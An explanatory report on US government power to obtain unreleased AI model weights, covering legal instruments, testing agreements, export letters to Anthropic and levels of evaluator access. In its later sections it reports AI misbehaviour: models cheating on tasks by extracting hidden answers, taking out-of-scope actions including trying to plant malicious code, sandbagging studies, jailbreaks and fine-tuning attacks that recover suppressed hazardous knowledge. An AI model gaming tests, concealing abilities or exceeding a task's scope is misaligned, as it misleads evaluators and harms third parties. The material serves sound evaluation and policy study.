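# Government power to obtain access to unreleased AI model weights

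## What are model weights, and what does it mean to compel access to them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A working model consists of its weights, its architecture (the layout of its calculations) and the code that runs it. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly keep the weights private and sell access to the models' outputs. Governments want to test these models before the public can use them, and some tests require the weights themselves or control over a running copy. Access is compelled when a developer faces a legal penalty for refusing it. As of December 2026, the United States relies instead on pressure and agreements with developers.

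### Weights, code, data and the chat window

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts the tokens into numbers and passes those through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by in those layers. They are close to random at the start of training. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a large model, it repeats this over trillions of tokens. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that studied the effects of publishing weights, describes the trained weights as an encoding of what the model has learned, which determines the output for any given input.

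Unlike source code, model weights are not written by programmers. A person can read source code line by line to find out what a program does, but a weights file is a very long list of numbers, and reading it teaches a person almost nothing. Testers have to run the model to find out what it can do. An agency that demanded only the "code" of an AI product might therefore receive a good description of how the model is built but not the weights needed to run it.

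Training data and architecture are distinct from the weights and harder to keep secret. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting weights from theft points out that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it, and that an engineer can memorise an architecture. The weights are the product of expensive training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

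Someone who uses a chat service never handles the weights. Their prompt goes to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back text. Testers who work this way, usually through an API (a programming interface), have query access. The difference between having the weights and having query access already matters in law. Under American export rules, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as releasing the technology, but it would be a considerable stretch to say the same of a chat reply. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) make a different distinction for free speech. They expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights.

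### One or two terabytes

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the learned values) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers of frontier models seldom publish their parameter counts, but a model with a trillion parameters would take up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter, or 2 terabytes at two bytes. Engineers can shrink the file by storing the numbers less precisely, a technique known as quantization. At half a byte per parameter, the same model would take up 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. In 2024, RAND likewise put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected it to grow.

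Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer them in about 27 minutes. Running the model takes more equipment. The weights normally sit in the memory of the chips that do the calculation, and two terabytes would fill 25 Nvidia H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Processing text takes additional memory. The size of the weights also helps a company guard them, because large transfers are easier to notice and block.

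Whoever has the file can keep using the model indefinitely. RAND lists only two other requirements. The holder needs computing power, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch how customers use it, close accounts, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy running elsewhere. According to the NTIA, a developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back or moderate their use, and users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls, so nobody could have recalled it afterwards.

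Weights held by a government agency have not been released publicly, and the agency may have a legal duty to protect its copy and later delete it. But the developer has no reliable technical way to check that the agency does so. The developer depends on the law, any contract it has signed and the agency's security, and if the copy were stolen, the loss would be permanent. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

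### What counts as unreleased

An unreleased model is a model, or a version of one saved during training, that the developer has not made available to the public. A model that only a few chosen companies can use still counts as unreleased.

The earliest unreleased versions of a model are checkpoints. Training a large model can take months, and the developer saves the weights at intervals so that it can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is a usable model, though usually cruder than the final product. The weights change with every training step, so an agency that demanded "the model" during training would have to specify which checkpoint it wanted. It would also have to say whether it wanted only the weights or the full saved state, which includes the other values needed to resume training and can be several times larger.

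Other models are finished and in use, but only inside the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to exist first within the firms that build them, and thought a growing number might stay there throughout their use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic said it used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of development. The two papers define internal deployment differently. Stix and colleagues limit it to systems that only the developer can use, while Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition suits a study of what might go wrong inside a laboratory,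 but the narrower one is more useful for the law of access, because an agency can usually buy query access to a model that is on the market but cannot buy any access to one that only its developer can use.

Versions of a model with the safeguards removed are easy to overlook because the product itself may already be on sale. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. They can also run the model without these protections. An official who wants to know what a thief could do with the weights needs to test the unprotected version, because the thief would soon have it. Developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards under testing agreements of May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. The Center for AI Standards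 and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026).

The main reason to examine a model before release is timing. The NTIA observes that researchers do most of their work on models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service argues that a review period gives agencies time to test a model for offensive and defensive cyber uses, and may reveal weaknesses or routes to abuse earlier. Early access has also improved safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), non-public versions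 of their classifiers. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the protections on a wide range of requests), and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Because both companies gave access voluntarily, this is better evidence for early testing than for compulsion.

### Four demands that are easy to confuse

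A government "getting access" to a model may mean any of four demands, and the power to make one of them does not include the power to make the others.

The most far-reaching form of compelled access is weight transfer, in which an agency demands a copy of the weights. The agency can then run, alter and duplicate them on its own machines without asking anyone's permission.

A demand to keep a copy available for testers leads to hosted testing, in which government staff work on a model that stays on the developer's machines or in a jointly controlled facility. How deeply they may access the model is a separate, technical question. The developer keeps custody but must preserve the version under test, which can matter a good deal for a checkpoint it would otherwise have deleted.

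Inspectors who enter a developer's premises may want to check that the weights are secure rather than test the model. They can do this by examining the locks on the server room, reading logs and questioning staff, without sending the model any prompts. Testers can also test a hosted model for weeks without any official entering the building.

A government can also demand that a developer stop or control a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement under the export rules and directing it to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the order as restricting who could use the models, not as requiring a copy or tests. A government can thus take a model off the market worldwide without learning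 anything more about its weights. An agency that obtains a copy for study, meanwhile, does not thereby gain any power to delay the model's release.

### The legal instruments, and where they come from

An administrative subpoena is a written demand for records or testimony that an agency issues without a judge's prior approval. If the recipient refuses, the agency must ask a court to enforce it, and the recipient can raise objections there before handing anything over. A search warrant requires a judge's advance approval, based on a showing of probable cause, and must specify where officers will search and what they may take. The owner usually can't challenge the warrant until after the search.

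In an inspection, officials visit a business to check whether it follows the rules. They normally need consent or a warrant, but courts make an exception for some inspections in closely regulated industries, which are so heavily supervised that business owners can expect such visits.

Where the law forbids an activity without a licence, the licensing agency can make access to model weights a condition of the licence, and a company that refuses cannot legally carry on the activity. Mark and Scher give the examples of aircraft designs, new drugs and nuclear reactors, whose makers must satisfy a federal agency before selling or operating them. They ask how a similar scheme for frontier models would fare in court.

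An emergency order rests on a statute that gives the president additional powers after he declares an emergency or makes another formal finding. The best known is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It was written for sanctions, and each such statute has its own limits.

A voluntary agreement binds a developer only if the developer consents, and the developer can decline without legal penalty. The CAISI agreements are voluntary, as is the framework under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), through which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The term "voluntary" is open to dispute, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing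 system.

All of these instruments except the agreement, which needs only a willing developer, must rest on existing legal authority. An American agency needs a statute, because it has only the powers that Congress has given it, as the Supreme Court stated in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* in 1986. In recent years the Court has added the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims authority over a matter of vast economic or political significance must point to clear words in a statute. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could run an approval scheme for AI models.

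The argument over the June letter depends on the same rule. Export law lets the Commerce Department control the "release" of technology to foreigners inside the United States. If a chat reply is not a release, the Harvard Law Review essay argues, the department had no authority to cut off foreign users in the country, however dangerous the models might be. The president cannot fill such a gap by executive order, because he can tell agencies how to use powers that a statute or the Constitution already supplies but cannot create new ones. For that reason, the Congressional Research Service treats mandatory testing before release as a choice for Congress.

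## What access does the US government have today, and how voluntary is it?

Federal testers examine unreleased models from five major developers under agreements each has signed with CAISI. An executive order of June 2026 added a second channel, led by the national security agencies, for models with strong cyber capabilities. A company that declines to take part in either faces no legal penalty. But in the same year the government used its export and procurement powers against Anthropic, and other developers could see how this hurt the company.

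### The CAISI agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Each company's memorandum gave the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

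On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret material that they could not send through a company's ordinary API.

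Neither announcement mentions weights, and the agreements are not public. The practices NIST describes could take place with or without a transfer of weights. A developer can switch off a model's safeguards and still keep the model on its own servers. Classified testing is slightly stronger evidence that a copy leaves the company, since classified networks are normally cut off from commercial ones, but a developer could also run the model in a cleared facility under its own control. It is therefore unknown whether CAISI has ever held the full weights of an unreleased American model. CAISI is interested in methods that would make holding the weights unnecessary. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research with a software non-profit on evaluating models that must stay confidential.

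Outsiders cannot easily judge how well CAISI uses its access. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics see this arrangement as a threat to CAISI's independence, while others see it as a route to more money and influence.

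### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had put off signing an earlier version nearly two weeks before because he worried it would get "in the way" of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Section 3 gave agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a system for reviewing frontier models.

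The agencies had to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's cyber capabilities and sets the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

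The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a company ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure.

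The White House's text of the order does not define "access", which could mean query access, hosted testing or a copy of the weights. The 30-day period ends at the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Section 3 gives no agency the power to reject a model then.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every power they hold under other laws. If export law allows the Commerce Department to demand a licence, it can still do so. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A developer that thought an agency had broken the promise of a voluntary system, or mishandled its model, would have to sue under a statute, a contract or the Constitution.

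A mandatory system would have needed a statute to authorize it, and the order invokes none. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, predicts that courts would quickly block any attempt to run one without a statute. But the classified benchmark could later serve a mandatory system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it the scaffolding that a workable mandatory system would need. Bills to require testing are already before Congress.

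The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary system may miss risks if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Companies that join may face more probing questions about their architecture, training data and the results of their own adversarial tests.

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. This is access to use models rather than test them, and a contract to use a model on a government network does not by itself entitle an agency to examine the next model before its release.

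### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to selected companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

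Most of what is known about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the last two criteria are not clearly defined. Open models are exempt, although Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering covering them too. During the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to release instead of early ones. Developers would then not have to expose rough checkpoints, but they would have less time to fix any problems the testers find.

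If the account of storage is accurate, officials expect to keep at least some models separate from the systems developers normally run them on. It is unclear from the account who would own the facility, or whether government staff could copy the weights or only send prompts. Those details would determine whether the framework amounts to hosted testing or weight transfer.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open, including whether companies that join may still share their models with foreign governments. No later release is known. Smaller developers who were not invited to the August meetings cannot tell whether the framework might cover their next model.

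### The September accord

In late September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a separate White House accord, also voluntary, on how companies police themselves. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and representatives of SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met in early December and set dates for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls and aims to have completed a review of its compliance by an independent board committee.

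None of the reported terms gives the government access to a model for testing. The companies hire the auditors, and in November the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The accord may even reduce demand for government testing if officials treat private audits as a substitute.

### The June letters to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department took the most forceful step of the year with its 12 June letter on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic also shut out American users, saying it could not separate them from foreigners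 at short notice.

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which the department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to semiconductor makers about specific Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. This letter was broader than earlier ones because it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

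The administration said it acted because Amazon had reported ways to jailbreak the models and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

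The letter rested on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out on Mondaq. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

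The main objection, raised in the Harvard Law Review essay, is that using a model over the internet is not an export. The department took that view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Congress is considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly be needed if the law already covered it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to require a licence for all foreigners everywhere.

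Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. The government then loosened the controls before any court had ruled on their legality. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. The government can now argue that the lawsuit is moot, but Legion can reply that the threat remains, because Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

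*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made three of these commitments: to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The letters, as reported, did not order Anthropic to hand over a copy or submit to tests. But when the company brought Fable 5 back, it also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models and safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research, according to SecurityBrief US.

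It is unclear how much the pressure contributed to that promise. Anthropic had been giving CAISI early access since 2024 and might have offered more anyway. But Anthropic made the offer just after the government had shown that it could take the company's main product off the market and had tied the product's return to cooperation on later models.

OpenAI received no such letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company described this as the best way to reach a wider release but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. This case is better evidence that a request can work like an order, because OpenAI waited even though the government invoked no law. However,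 the request concerned the release, and OpenAI had already shown the government what the model could do.

### The supply-chain designation

The government's dispute with Anthropic had begun months earlier, over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. The designation can exclude a company from defence contracts and from the work of other contractors.

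Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic unlawfully for publicly criticising the government's position. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute while it considered the case. In June, Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the designation, and Fortune (2026) described the court battle as unresolved.

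The case matters for access even though it does not concern testing before release. A developer negotiating the terms on which it supplies a model to the government now has to consider what else the government buys from it, licenses or regulates. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Judge Lin's ruling suggests that this leverage has a limit, because the Pentagon may choose another supplier but may not use procurement law to punish a company for what it says.

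### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company for something, argue for it and warn of the dangers of refusing. But they violate the First Amendment when they threaten legal consequences to make someone suppress speech, even without a formal order. In the leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it wrote to distributors naming titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because distributors could not be expected to treat the notices as mere advice.

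In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court unanimously applied the rule to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by insurers if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would be unlawful coercion if true. It considered Vullo's tone, her power over the insurers, how they understood her and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. The decision only allowed the case to continue, and an appeals court later held Vullo immune from damages because earlier cases had not made the violation clear enough.

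A developer could make some use of these factors. The Commerce Department has power over exports, and since June any company would understand a request from Lutnick with that power in mind. But both cases protect speech, and an official who asks to test a model is not asking anyone to stop speaking. Mark and Scher also expect that the weights themselves probably fall outside the First Amendment. A request to delay a release would be closer to what the cases prohibit, if courts come to treat publishing a model as speech. A demand that the model give politically acceptable answers would be closer still.

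The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions covers more than speech. Under it, the government may not make someone give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could refuse altogether. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency would not let a landowner build unless he gave up more of his land or paid for work on public land elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that such a demand must be connected to the harm the building would cause and roughly proportionate to it.

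If the Commerce Department offered a developer an export licence in exchange for a permanent copy of its weights, the developer could draw an analogy to *Koontz*. If the weights are property, it could argue that the demand went far beyond what the risk of diversion justified, because better safeguards would address that risk. No court has applied *Koontz* to an AI model, and judges might limit it to land.

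These doctrines help only a developer that is willing to sue, and a frontier developer may value the government's goodwill more than a legal victory. A company that agrees to a request usually cannot claim coercion later unless it can prove a threat. Customers and competitors who object to the arrangement would have to show that government pressure, not the company's own judgement, caused their injury. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to official pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs lacked such proof.

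### The case for flexible tools, and the case against

The administration defends the controls as a fast response to a danger. It believed that users could bypass the safeguards of a model already on the market and use its hacking abilities. Congress could not have passed a law in time, but the Commerce Department acted within three days of the release. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Flexible measures are also easy to withdraw, and these controls lasted 18 days. Secrecy has a purpose too, because a published cyber threshold would show adversaries what the NSA can measure and show developers how to stay just below it.

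Some critics see a case for letting the government restrict models. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set by statute. They object to a power whose criteria and limits outsiders can't see. Under such a power, officials could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, and the public couldn't tell whether the reason was technical or political. Just Security noted that the choice of Anthropic had already led to such speculation, given the February designation.

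Critics on the right as well as the left say the system amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval regime. The evidence for this is stronger for release than for access. The government has taken one company's models off the market and delayed another's launch, and both companies then needed its approval to proceed. There is no public case of the government penalising a developer for refusing to let it test a model or for withholding the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed testing agreements in 2024, well before the events of June, so fear of export controls cannot explain that decision.

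Companies now signing or renewing agreements know what happened to Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the government can suspend developers' main products with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen, and that only legislation would bind both this administration and the next. The Center for American Progress recommends that any power to restrict a model be subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

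## How much access does a government test need?

Government testers can answer most questions about an unreleased model without a copy of its weights, but they often need more than an ordinary chat window. Several kinds of access lie between these two, and each lets testers find things they would otherwise miss but requires the developer to give up some secrecy or control. The kind of access also matters legally, because a court asked to enforce a demand will consider how relevant and how burdensome it is.

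Much of the vocabulary for levels of access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access lets a tester query the model, grey-box access adds a partial view of its internals, and white-box access is unrestricted and includes the weights. At the time, the known outside audits of leading models had mostly been black-box. Casper and colleagues objected that a finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but cannot rule one out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and as less risky than the stronger kinds. It leaves open when a test needs more.

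### Queries, with the safeguards on and off

An agency that sends prompts to the finished product learns what an ordinary user could get out of it. The agency needs only modest hardware and a few skilled staff, and the developer reveals little. But if the model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the safeguards may be hiding it.

To find out which, testers need a version without the safeguards. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which they have not trained to refuse, and switch off its classifiers. CAISI has often tested models this way, and so has METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. For METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided API access to both the final model and a version without guardrails (METR, 2026).

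This kind of access is riskier for everyone. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack. The model can also cause harm without a malicious tester. UK AISI ran cyber tests with the misuse filters off and an internet connection on, and in 122 runs of seven models it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. An agency that tests unprotected models therefore needs an isolated network and people to watch it.

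A government test also needs engineers. OpenAI notes that testers used to treat models like chatbots, but current models use tools and work through many steps, so testers have to build realistic settings for them. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate how much a test can depend on that work. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Better tasks would probably help more with this problem than deeper access to the model.

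### Probabilities and reasoning traces

A tester who can see the tokens a model produces, but not their probabilities, has to estimate rare behaviour by prompting the model repeatedly. If the model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some APIs can return the logarithms of the probabilities as well. A tester can then add them up to get the probability of a whole answer:

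log P(answer) = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + ...

This takes a single pass through the model instead of 30,000 attempts. It works only for wording the tester has written out in advance, and a model can express the same dangerous idea in many ways. The agency needs some statistical skill but hardly any extra hardware. The developer takes a larger risk because a tester may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture from these numbers, as Charnock and colleagues warn.

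Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, are the text that many models write before they answer. Developers often hide the raw version from customers, partly because a competitor could train its own model on it. A trace can help a tester tell whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it, refused, or deliberately underperformed.

Testers' access to traces has been uneven. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They had the full traces for three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI did give METR the raw traces of GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied raw traces from their most capable internal models. Commercial secrecy evidently does not always prevent this level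 of access, at least for a tester the companies have chosen to work with.

### Permission to fine-tune

Testers who can fine-tune a model may recover abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed. The best evidence comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, "unlearn" hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge from 65 versions, including one from earlier work, using five prompt-based attacks and six that altered the model's weights or internal states.

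On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. UK AISI contributed another prompt-based attack, which it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. One of the more successful unlearning methods had cut the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Each fine-tuning run used at most 128 examples. But all the versions derive from one small model, and a frontier model may behave differently.

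Fine-tuning is less reliable for detecting whether a model is hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, set two teams against each other. The first team trained five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which simulated "sandbagging", in which a model conceals what it can do. The other three did not sandbag but had quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

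The second team, of three or four people, had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals, and classified one model correctly. It wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbagging. With permission to train the models and up to 80 more hours, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

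Yet training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. An agency that wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because it can measure the model's abilities after training. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked by a password may be easier to unlock than models that come to underperform on their own.

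If the developer offers fine-tuning through an API, the training runs on the developer's chips. The agency supplies the training examples and the experts who write them. The developer has a more dangerous version of its model on its servers during the test, and a leak of the examples or of the weaknesses they exposed could help an attacker.

### Activations and gradients

The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from each prompt. Gradients show how the output would change if an input, an activation or a weight changed slightly, so testers can use them to search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail.

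Testers can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to recognise patterns in a model's activations, such as those that accompany deception. They can also strengthen or suppress a pattern and watch how the model's behaviour changes, which researchers call steering. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview. Anthropic found mentions of a possible test in the model's written reasoning 0.8% of the time, but used probes and related tools to estimate its unspoken awareness at 6.5%. Apollo tests models for deception on behalf of developers and has an interest in deeper access, though the figures come from Anthropic.

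Probe readings are uncertain. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, probes flagged one model that was deliberately underperforming across many tests, but they also raised false alarms over unusual behavior in honest models. An agency needs specialists to interpret the results as well as software to record them.

Developers mainly worry that testers could reconstruct the model from what they observe. According to Casper and colleagues, withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent this. A tester can do little with a small sample of the weights, but some calculations that combine weights with activations may reveal enough to reconstruct the rest.

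### Deep access without a copy

There are three main ways to let testers work inside a hosted model, and a test can combine them.

The simplest arrangement is a secure room on the developer's premises. The developer screens the testers, who leave their own devices outside and work at terminals with no internet connection. Staff check any notes or results before testers take them out. Apollo Research has suggested using a SCIF, the type of room in which the US government handles classified material. Casper and colleagues compare the idea to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Secure rooms suit tests that testers adapt as they work, but they require travel and supervision, and the developer may be able to watch the work. An agency also cannot bring classified test questions into a room that isn't cleared for classified material.

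Testers can instead write code for the developer to run on the model. The developer gives them a mock model, which has the same structure as the real one but not its trained weights. The testers write and debug their test on the mock, then submit the code. The developer checks that the code will not copy the weights, runs it on the real model and returns the results. The testers don't have to enter the developer's building, but the developer reads the test before it runs. If the results suggest a new test, the developer has to review that one too.

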